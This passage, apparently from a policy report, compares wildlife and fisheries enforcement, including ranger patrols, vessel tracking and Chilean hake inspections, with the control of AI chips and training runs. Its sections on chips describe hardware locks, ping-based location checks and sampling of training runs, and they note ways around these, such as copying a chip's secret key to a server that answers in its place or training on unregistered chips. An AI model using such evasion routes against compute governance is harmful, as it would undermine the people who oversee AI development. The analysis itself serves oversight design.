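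In *Are ranger patrols effective in reducing poaching-related threats within protected areas?*, Moore, Mulindahabi and colleagues (2018) analysed 17,785 patrols in Rwanda's Nyungwe National Park between 2006 and 2015. They divided the park into 1,169 squares of up to one square kilometre and noted whether each patrol found a sign of poaching in a square, such as a snare or a camp. They used repeated visits to estimate the yearly probability that threats disappeared from a square that had them (*ε*) and the yearly probability that threats appeared in a square that had none (*γ*).

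More visits greatly increased the chance that threats disappeared (*ε*), but had no discernible effect on the chance that new ones appeared (*γ*), which averaged about 40 per cent a year. This limits how far patrols can reduce the share of squares under threat. That share levels off at *γ*/(*γ* + *ε*), when as many squares lose threats as gain them. The last column of the table gives this level for the average *γ*. It is only a rough guide, because *γ* was higher deep inside the park than near its edge.

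| Ranger visits to a square per year | Chance that threats disappear within a year | Long-run share of squares under threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 85% |
| 10 | 12% | 77% |
| 20 | 20% | 67% |
| 50 | 57% | 41% |

Threats would remain in two squares out of five even with about one visit a week. Poachers may have been moving from well-patrolled squares to others nearby. Still, the estimated share of squares under threat fell from 69 per cent in 2006 to 58 per cent in 2016, so the patrols probably reduced threats overall.

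Nyungwe and Kruger may differ because of how much poachers stood to gain. Much of the poaching in Nyungwe involved snares, which local people commonly set for meat, while Kruger faced syndicates selling one of the most valuable wildlife products in the world. This explanation would fit the contrast between local hunters and organised gangs in Luangwa. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the studies also measured different things, and a square with one snare counted the same as a square with a hundred.

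### Why patrol records mislead

In Nyungwe, the estimated share of squares under threat fell between 2006 and 2015, even though rangers found more threats. They found 2,759 in 2006 and 9,473 in 2015, and the share of squares where they found any rose from about 20 per cent to 51 per cent. A manager who looked only at these raw records would have concluded that the patrols were failing.

Recorded threats rose because the rangers were looking more often and becoming better at it. A single patrol had about a 6 per cent chance of detecting a threat in 2006 and 13 per cent in 2015. With a chance *p* per visit, *K* visits detect a threat with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If rangers visited each square five times in 2006 and 15 times in 2015 (assumed numbers), they would have detected threats in 27 per cent of the threatened squares in 2006 and 88 per cent in 2015. If 69 per cent of squares were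 under threat at the start and 58 per cent at the end, the share of squares with a recorded threat would have risen from 18 to 51 per cent, very close to what the rangers reported.

Wildlife agencies often try to correct for this by dividing offences found by patrol days, a measure called catch per unit effort. If that number falls as patrols increase, they take it as a sign of deterrence. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, show that this inference can be badly wrong. If demand for wild meat happens to decline over the same years in which a park hires more rangers, offences per patrol day will fall as patrols rise, even when the rangers have deterred no one.

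They propose comparing changes instead of levels. For each period, the manager calculates the change in catch per unit effort (offences per patrol day) from the period before, and plots it against the preceding change in patrol effort. If patrols deter poachers, offences per patrol day should fall after patrols increase and rise after patrols are cut, so the points slope downwards. A steady decline in demand lowers every point by about the same amount, so it doesn't create a slope.

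Dobson and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, in which they knew whether deterrence was present. It gave the right answer under every combination of patrol pattern and outside trend, while the usual plot gave at least one wrong answer under each patrol pattern. But using the method requires a rough estimate of how quickly poachers respond to patrols. It also works poorly when evidence lasts a long time, as a wire snare does, because rangers may find it months after the poacher set it. In the simulations, a line through the points explained 89 per cent of the variation when evidence vanished after one period, but only 2 per cent when nine-tenths of it survived into the next. The simulations also left out displacement from one area to another.

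Statistics on AI enforcement are likely to have the same bias. The rise in American export indictments in 2025, for example, could mean more smuggling, more investigation or both. A rise in incident reports to a regulator could mean that AI has become more dangerous or that developers have become more honest. The method of Dobson and colleagues needs data from many periods, which a regulator that opens a few large cases a year won't have. In the Serengeti, researchers could check the patrol records against counts of animals. The nearest equivalent for chip diversion would be to estimate how many restricted chips are running in China without relying on the number of smugglers caught.

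### Chips that stop working

Dehorning is one way of preventing crime by making the target less rewarding. Kuiper and colleagues mention another, in which researchers in Venezuela took parrot chicks out of their nests each night and returned them in the morning, which greatly reduced poaching. How well this approach would work for AI can only be inferred, and it depends on what the offender wants.

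A chip smuggler sells computing power, so the closest counterpart to dehorning is a chip that works only with a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several designs. In one, the manufacturer builds thousands of tiny circuits into the chip, each controlling logic the chip needs to work. Each circuit has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes, and only a new licence, cryptographically signed by the licensing authority, can top it up. When the allowance runs out, the circuits halt and the chip stops working. Ten thousand of these circuits would add less than 1 per cent to the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In a milder design, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a smuggler would need 100 such chips to match one licensed chip. A licence could also require the chip to prove its location.

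Neither design is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts hardware off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If the firms had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, they would reach that point between late 2031 and 2034.

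Some of the parts already exist. The H100 has secret keys built in at the factory, checks that its firmware is genuine and can prove to another computer what it is running. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But these products mainly have to resist ordinary customers and hackers, while a licensed AI chip might have to withstand a government laboratory with physical access to it. The record of secure hardware is not encouraging. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into SGX, the protected area in Intel's processors.

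A locked chip would also keep some value for smugglers, much as the stump of a dehorned rhino's horn does for poachers. If a smuggler diverts a chip just after its licence is renewed, the buyer can use it until the allowance runs out. Shorter licences would reduce that value, as more frequent dehorning limits regrowth, but they would also make honest owners more dependent on the licensing authority.

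Chips sold before the locks arrived are a bigger problem. Like Kruger's horned rhinos, they would remain a target, because smugglers could still trade them at a profit, perhaps at higher prices than before. But unlike a horn, an old chip loses value as better ones appear, so the profit from smuggling old chips should shrink on its own, provided the locks on new chips work.

Unlike dehorning, a lock can be undone, because the computing power is still inside the chip. Someone who defeats one chip's lock may be able to do the same to every chip of that design, so licensing would probably work better against ordinary smugglers than against a state. Licensing also creates a political problem that dehorning doesn't. Whoever issues the licences could switch off data centres in other countries, which gives those countries a reason to buy their chips elsewhere.

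### Taking away the customers

For a company that deploys an unsafe model, the prize is mostly revenue, and a regulator can reduce it without new hardware. The European Commission, for example, can keep a model off the market. Cloud providers can suspend a customer's account or refuse to run an unlicensed model, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this kind of control as deployable now. Buyers can also reduce revenue by refusing to buy, as a Chilean campaign urged consumers to do with illegally caught fish.

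Blocking a model only in the EU could leave the developer with most of the prize. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer skips a safety test to launch three months early, and would earn $100 million a month worldwide, a quarter of it in the EU. If the Commission blocks the model from the first day until the developer has done the test, the developer loses $75 million and keeps the other $225 million. The Commission would do better to block the model for longer than the time the developer saved. A year-long block would take away $300 million in European revenue, including $225 million that a developer who tested first would have earned, and would cancel the gain from launching early.

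Also, a block is more certain than a fine only if the regulator acts quickly. A developer that sells a model for two years before anyone objects has made most of its profit. Cloud providers cannot block customers who run models on their own computers, and customers refused by one provider can try another in a country with weaker rules.

Some developers want a lead over their rivals more than immediate sales, and they keep what they learned from training a model even if a regulator bans its sale. Open-weight models are harder still to control this way, because a developer may release one for free, leaving the regulator no sales to block.

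## Can chips be tracked the way fishing vessels are?

Nobody has yet built chip locks that would work like dehorning. Until someone does, an agency that wants to keep AI chips from forbidden buyers has to track the chips. Fisheries agencies have had the same problem with boats for decades, and now combine several tracking methods because each misses something.

### How agencies watch boats

The official method of tracking fishing vessels is a vessel monitoring system, or VMS. As a condition of the licence, the owner installs a sealed satellite unit that transmits the boat's identity and position, typically every hour or two. The data goes to a monitoring centre in the flag state, the country that registered the vessel, and most governments keep it confidential. Staff at the centre can see that a trawler has entered a closed area, but not what is in its nets. They can't see boats that have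 no unit.

Engineers designed the automatic identification system, or AIS, to prevent collisions. An AIS transponder broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds. Other ships, coastal stations and satellites can receive the signal, so researchers can follow fleets whose governments publish nothing. Software can often detect fishing from a boat's speed and turns. But countries differ on which fishing boats must carry AIS, and a skipper can switch the transponder off or enter a false identity.

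Satellite radar can detect a vessel without the skipper's cooperation. The satellite sends pulses at the sea and records the echoes, and a metal hull shows up as a bright spot, even at night or through cloud. Analysts then look for an AIS signal from the same place and time. If there is none, they have found an untracked vessel, though the image doesn't show its name or flag. The satellites researchers mostly use pass over a given stretch of coast only every several days and miss most boats shorter than about 15 metres.

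Agencies put observers on board to learn about the catch itself. An observer counts and measures fish, notes what the crew throws back, and reports to the national agency or a regional fisheries body. Observers are expensive and can't watch around the clock, and the skipper always knows when one is aboard. Cameras cost less, but they miss anything that happens out of frame. They film the deck and the hauling gear, and someone on shore watches the footage later.

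In British Columbia's hook-and-line groundfish fishery, reviewers check only about a tenth of the recorded fishing, chosen at random, against the skipper's logbook. If the two disagree by too much, the owner may have to pay for a full review. The skipper can't know which hauls the reviewers will pick, so the safest course is to log all of them honestly.

### How much of the fleet is out of sight

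Paolo and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 to measure how much AIS misses. Those waters hold more than three-quarters of the world's industrial activity at sea, according to EnterpriseAM's *A new study maps undisclosed industrial activity at sea* (2024). The researchers compared each ship in the images with AIS records and trained a model to judge which unmatched ships were probably fishing. They found that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels.

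The missing boats also distort comparisons between regions. Global Fishing Watch reports in *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space* that seven out of ten fishing vessels on radar images were in Asia and only one was in Europe. In public AIS tracking data, the two regions appear to have similar amounts of fishing because European boats were more likely to broadcast.

Boats that aren't publicly tracked may still be operating legally. Some of these boats carry a VMS unit that only their government can see, and others come from countries that don't require AIS.

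Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, studied boats that carry AIS but seem to turn it off on purpose. To exclude reception problems, they counted only gaps in the signal of more than 12 hours, at least 50 nautical miles from shore, in waters where satellites usually receive AIS well. They found over 55,000 such gaps between 2017 and 2019, which hid up to 6 per cent of the vessels' activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. The gaps clustered near the waters of Argentina and West Africa and in the north-west Pacific, where officials already suspected illegal fishing.

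The two studies measure different things, so their figures shouldn't be added together. But they suggest that boats outside the public system are a bigger gap in monitoring than boats that temporarily leave it.

Two papers published in *Science* in July 2025 looked at fishing inside marine protected areas. Raynor and colleagues studied 1,380 areas that ban industrial fishing. On average, they detected one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. Seguin and colleagues studied coastal protected areas of all kinds and found industrial fishing vessels in almost half of them. About two-thirds of those vessels were untracked. The two results are compatible because many protected areas allow industrial fishing.

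Raynor and colleagues' result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that surveillance keeps boats out, because governments often put strict reserves in remote waters where few boats fished anyway. The study also found that nearly 90 per cent of the fishing vessels that radar detected in these reserves had no matching AIS signal, so an agency using AIS alone would have missed them.

### What a missing signal proves

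A gap in a boat's track proves only that nobody received its signal. The skipper may have been fishing illegally, but may also have been hiding from pirates, keeping a fishing ground secret from rivals, or sailing with a broken transponder.

A gap in a boat's tracking record is more suspicious when gaps are rare among honest boats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 trips out of 1,000 are illegal, and that gaps occur on 60 per cent of illegal trips and 10 per cent of legal ones. That makes 30 illegal trips with gaps and 95 legal ones, so a trip with a gap has a 24 per cent chance of being illegal. More generally, a gap multiplies the odds of an offence by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of illegal trips with a gap and *b* is the share of legal trips with one. Here the gap multiplies the odds by six, which would justify an inspection but not a fine.

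An agency can make gaps more informative in two ways. It can look for a second source, such as a radar image that shows a ship of the right length inside a reserve during the gap. Or it can make failing to report an offence. In the EU, a skipper whose VMS unit fails at sea has to report the boat's position by other means every few hours, and can't leave port again until the unit works. Honest skippers then leave fewer unexplained gaps, which lowers *b*, and the agency doesn't have to prove what a boat was doing to punish its skipper for not reporting.

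Many chips are already unaccounted for. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or in transit, and the two counts aren't enough to determine which.

### How many chips have reached China

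Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Newer chips count for more than one, so the median corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips.

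The estimate combines two calculations of the same quantity. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal trade, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all diversion.

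A simplified calculation, using single numbers in place of Epoch AI's ranges, shows how much depends on that assumption. Counting three-quarters of the chips in the Super Micro case, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. If four-fifths of that total is accurate, about 153,000 remain.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
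|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full model randomly samples every uncertain number many thousands of times. For this half of the estimate, it gives a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

The second calculation starts from the buyers' side. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise. Reporters counted more than 70 dealers in one investigation in 2024 and nearly 100 in another. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, and adds some for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives a median of about 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

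The two medians are reassuringly close, but the calculations aren't fully independent. Both rely heavily on journalism, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Averaging the two estimates also makes the final range narrower than either range alone, which is justified only if their errors are mostly separate. Two earlier estimates gave similar figures, but one inspired Epoch AI's method and was also the starting point for the other.

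In Rwanda's Nyungwe park, repeated ranger visits to the same squares let researchers work out how often a patrol missed a snare. Epoch AI has no comparable data on chip smuggling, so it based its detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argued that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments. That is plausible, but the estimate is still a guess based on other crimes.

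### Timing a chip's reply

BIS, the American export-control agency, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export, according to an expert quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The agency relies on trade data, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but these devices track only the shipments that agents choose in advance.

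Location verification means technical or physical checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. In an October 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds: inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and geolocation. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) is an interview with Feldgoise about the results. A useful method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The only two that met all four criteria were physical inspection and a form of geolocation that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message.

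The timing method, called ping-based location verification, works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which proves that the right chip answered, and measures the round-trip time *t*.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is within 300 kilometres of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply through fibre, and more than 17 even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

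A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it arrive faster than physics allows, so the chip can appear further away than it is, but not closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged such methods harder to fake than GPS for this reason, though less precise. The main way to cheat, which a capable state might manage, is to extract a chip's secret key and put it in a computer in, say, Singapore, which can then reply in time while the chip runs in China.

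CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city. The method also can't show who is using a chip. If a chip doesn't respond, BIS learns only that it didn't respond, much like a fisheries officer looking at a gap in a vessel's track.

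Feldgoise therefore describes location checks as a source of leads. A chip that turns up in the wrong place gives investigators a reason to visit the buyer, and smugglers have to spend money to get around the checks. That cost should deter some of them, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many. As with the New England trawlers, more leads will help only if BIS has the staff to follow them up.

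The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. The team still wants inspections as a supplement, especially for following up on a suspicious result.

Nvidia introduced its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. Customers use it to prove the identity and location of their chips, and BIS uses the records in its audits. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Even if each chip had the power of two and a half H100s, together they would make up only about 1 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025,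 based on Epoch AI's figures.

Fleet Intelligence also relies on signed reports that only Nvidia's two most recent generations of chips support, so it can't cover the older H100s that made up much of the smuggling in 2024. Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia has not announced a start date or a penalty for companies that refuse. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

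### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would legally require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In November, senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. It had not become law by early December.

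Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main terms of the March version:

- Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department must require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits on site, and the department decides which ones count.
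- Within the same year, the department must issue a rule that makes companies tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in an allowed place, or when there is evidence of tampering. The rule has to allow a reasonable time for repairs.
- The department must assess stronger mechanisms within two years of the Act becoming law, and then has up to two more years to require them.
- The department may keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip, but doesn't have to.

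The reporting duty, the closest parallel to the EU's rule on broken VMS units, would help distinguish diverted chips from honestly owned ones that have gone silent. Suppose that 1 per cent of exported chips have been diverted to China and never respond, and that 5 per cent of honestly owned chips are also silent in a given month because of repairs, power cuts or network faults. Out of 10,000 chips, 100 diverted ones and 495 honestly owned ones would be silent, so a silent chip would have only a 17 per cent chance of being in China. But an honest owner can reconnect a chip or show it to an inspector. Once the time for repairs has passed, most of the honestly owned chips will have been accounted for, and those still silent will be worth investigating.

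The chip industry opposes the bill. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, replies that Nvidia staff said in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated ping-based checks on H100s, which is better evidence than Foster's account. But a demonstration doesn't show that the checks would work on millions of chips whose owners may want to cheat, so "untested" was a fairer criticism than "infeasible".

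Nvidia has also said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids them. But the sentence it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still add such a switch by choice. The Act would therefore give chips something like a transponder, without requiring the locks that could make a stolen chip worthless.

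Some data centres have no internet connection for security reasons, so they can't answer a ping. The group replies that the bill allows audits instead. The exception is sensible, but smugglers could exploit it if companies could claim it easily and audits were rare.

Another complaint is that vetted customers in Malaysia already face a new layer of compliance under American rules on remote access. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base there, made this complaint in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), but said he would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. Skippers might likewise agree to carry a transponder if it meant fewer delays in port.

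Rehman objects that the bill is too slow. The original version gave the department 180 days to require basic mechanisms, and the revised text doubles the wait. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic checks might not begin until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until late 2030. Meanwhile, smugglers would keep moving chips that have no mechanism.

### Boats and chips compared

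| | Fishing vessels | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Several million, most of them small boats | Over 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, in far fewer data centres |
| Movement | Constant while fishing | Rare after installation |
| Signal | Radio broadcasts, plus a radar echo when the transponder is off | A reply over a network, if the owner keeps the chip connected |
| Cost of a check | High for observers and patrols, low for transponders | High for visits, low for pings |

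Inspectors can check many chips in one visit, even though chips are numerous, because owners install them in servers and put the servers in data centres by the thousand. Chips are harder to track in transit. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies once sent employees to watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, which is expensive and open to abuse. Between the factory and the final user, a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them could divert it.

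Chip movements are easier to monitor than boat movements. A trawler can enter a reserve, fill its nets and leave in an afternoon, so an agency needs its position at least every hour or two. A company that buys a smuggled chip wants to use it for years, and with monthly checks it would get at most a month's use before the chip failed a location check. Relocating a chip is also unusual enough to be suspicious in itself, unlike moving a boat.

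Chips are harder to monitor than fishing vessels because a chip inside a building gives off no signal that a satellite can identify. Radar lets a fisheries agency find boats whose owners want to stay hidden, and it gave Paolo and colleagues an independent count of the untracked fleet. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether the chips inside came from Nvidia or a Chinese manufacturer. Tracking can therefore show that a registered chip has disappeared, but not where it went. The Chip Security Act would also leave out chips already abroad, which may be the equivalent of boats that never carried AIS.

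The low cost of pings could also lead a chip regulator to treat its automatic map of compliant chips as complete. At sea, agencies learned from radar how incomplete AIS data were. Random physical audits would help check the chip map, much as British Columbia's reviewers check logbooks against video.

### What the chips are computing

A chip can be in a permitted place and still be used for forbidden work. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, lists three ways around American export controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. Location checks can help with the first two, but not with a Chinese company that rents chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia, because those chips never move. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location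 of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same point about a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. That is a good argument against relying on location alone, but smuggled chips still matter, and location checks can help to find them.

The same distinction exists at sea, where a VMS unit shows where a boat is and a deck camera shows what it catches. To enforce rules on how developers train AI, a regulator would need something closer to the camera. The usage data that cloud operators already hold are more like a record of a boat's speed and turns. They can suggest that a large training run is under way, but not what the model is for.

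Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a more direct check. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a log of the training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would later collect records from a sample of chips, rerun short pieces of the training and check whether the results matched the log. A developer who hid a training run would have to explain weights that no logged run could have produced.

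Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a secret run uses a share *s* of the chips, a random sample of *k* chips includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If a company uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a secret run, *s* is 1 per cent, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips. If the run used only 100 chips, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Large runs, which worry regulators most, are therefore the easiest to detect.

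This only works if the inspectors have a complete list of chips to sample from. A developer with 1,000 unregistered chips could train on those and pass every inspection, so Shavit's proposal includes monitoring the supply chain to stop anyone from building up a large untracked stock. Location verification would help keep the list accurate, though it can't show what a chip computes. The proposal also needs secure firmware, and developers would have to trust inspectors with valuable secrets by letting them rerun parts of their training. Skippers have a similar worry about cameras and position data, because a record of where a boat fishes well is worth money to its competitors.

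## What happens when people learn how inspectors work?

Random sampling catches cheats only if they can't prepare for the check, and people who face repeated inspections get better at preparing. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) measured how quickly this happens through an experiment in Chilean fish markets.

### A September without hake

Pacific hake is the fish that low- and middle-income Chileans eat most, and overfishing has badly depleted it. The government bans catching or selling hake every September, when they breed. The national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, struggles to police the fishers, who go out at night in small boats from hundreds of coastal villages. In 2015, it targeted vendors who sell hake in street markets. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

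The experiment covered 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together from one market to another on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned the circuits to four groups: 41 got only inspections, 14 were in towns that got only a consumer campaign, 42 had both and 9 had neither. Inspectors visited either once or twice a week. Separately, the visits either followed a regular schedule, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine, or came on random days. For the campaign, Sernapesca handed out 80,000 flyers, put up 3,000 posters and mailed letters to 20,400 addresses, asking people not to eat hake that month.

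Inspectors' records can't show how much illegal fish the inspectors missed, so the researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers, mostly women in their forties, who looked like the markets' usual customers. They visited stalls about 900 times and tried to buy hake, asking for it even if none was on display. The shoppers didn't know which markets were in which group, and the inspectors didn't know there was a study. The researchers never told Sernapesca which vendors had offered hake to a shopper.

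### What a visit teaches

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, like Becker, assume that a vendor compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty. They add that vendors learn from each visit. A visit suggests that inspections are common, which makes selling hake look riskier. But it also shows how inspectors search, and a vendor who learns where they don't look can sell more safely.

A vendor who sells hake openly gains *g* a day but risks a fine *f* if inspectors visit. If the vendor thinks the chance of a visit is *v*, selling openly is worth *g* − *v* × *f*. Hiding the fish reduces the gain by *c*, because shoppers can't see it, but gives the vendor a chance *e* of escaping the fine during a visit. Hiding is therefore worth *g* − *v* × (1 − *e*) × *f* − *c*, which is more than selling openly is worth when *v* × *e* × *f* is greater than *c*. Visits tend to increase both *v* and *e*.

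In the model, the vendor estimates *v* by adding recent experience to a prior belief. Suppose the vendor starts as if they had already seen one inspection in 20 market days. After four more in the next eight days, the estimate is 5 out of 28, or 18 per cent. The table for this vendor uses the real $200 fine and invented values for everything else, including a gain of $30 a day and a hiding cost of $5.

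| | Estimated chance of a visit | Chance that hiding works | Profit from selling openly | Profit from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 10% | $20 | $16 |
| After 4 visits in 8 days | 18% | 10% | −$6 | −$7 |
| After 8 visits in 16 days | 25% | 70% | −$20 | $10 |

The vendor sells openly at first, then stops, and later resumes selling but hides the fish. The last four visits made the vendor more worried about inspectors, but they also made selling profitable again.

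The case for fewer inspections applies only while vendors are still learning to hide. The model assumes a limit to how well hiding can work, and once vendors reach it, extra visits can still deter them but can't teach them to hide better. In the researchers' simulation, frequent inspections did better at first, worse for a while, and better again in the long run.

### What the shoppers found

Before the inspections began, about 43 per cent of vendors in the control markets were selling hake. Sales then fell sharply in every group, including the control group. The table shows how much further sales of hake in any form fell in the other groups, and how much Sernapesca spent per fish saved.

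| | Extra fall in the share of stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer campaign | 13 | $4.98 |
| All inspections | 13 | $6.05 |
| Unpredictable inspections | 19 | $4.51 |
| Predictable inspections | 6 | $13.11 |
| Inspections once a week | 16 | $4.13 |
| Inspections twice a week | 7 | $17.79 |

The clearest result is that unpredictable inspections had a larger effect than predictable ones (19 points compared with 6). If predictability made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4 per cent of the time (p = 0.036). The size of the benefit is much less certain. Only nine circuits had neither inspections nor the campaign, so comparisons with this control group are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of unpredictable inspections runs from about 1 to 38 points.

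Displacement seems to be part of the explanation. Vendors who always met inspectors at the same market sold more hake at the other markets on their circuit. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Sernapesca chose which market within a circuit to visit instead of selecting it at random.

The result for visit frequency could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The week-by-week pattern does fit the learning model, since the two schedules had similar effects early in the month and the vendors with more visits sold more hake by the end. But the researchers hadn't specified their tests of the learning model before seeing the data, which makes a chance match more likely. Cost is a stronger argument against twice-weekly visits, since they cost almost twice as much as weekly ones and would have been worse value even if both schedules had worked equally well.

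### Fish in the cooler

The inspections cut visible sales of fresh hake by 18 percentage points. When the researchers included hidden fish and fish that vendors claimed to have frozen before the ban, the estimate fell to 13 points and was no longer statistically significant. An agency that counted only the fish on display would have overestimated its success.

Vendors hid hake in coolers behind their price boards, and regular customers knew to ask for it. Others put fresh hake on ice and passed it off as frozen fish from August. Selling frozen hake in September was also illegal, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many of these vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell supposedly frozen hake.

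More vendors used these tricks as they gained experience with inspections. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit almost all of them were. The shoppers also found both tricks in control markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, but neither in those farther away, which suggests that vendors had heard about the inspections from one another.

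Vendors in markets that had only the consumer campaign didn't hide or freeze their fish either. Hiding hake in a cooler can get a vendor past an inspector, but it doesn't help if customers no longer want hake. The campaign cut both visible and total sales by 13 points, although the estimate for total sales falls just short of the usual standard of significance. Adding the campaign to inspections produced no clear extra benefit. The Chilean government expanded the campaign the next year, partly because it expected vendors to keep finding new ways around inspections.

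A campaign like this would probably do little to reduce chip diversion. Many people who bought hake didn't object to the ban and could eat another fish, whereas Chinese companies buy smuggled chips because they can't get them legally. Publicity might work better on businesses that buy AI services, if they worry that an untested model could harm their customers.

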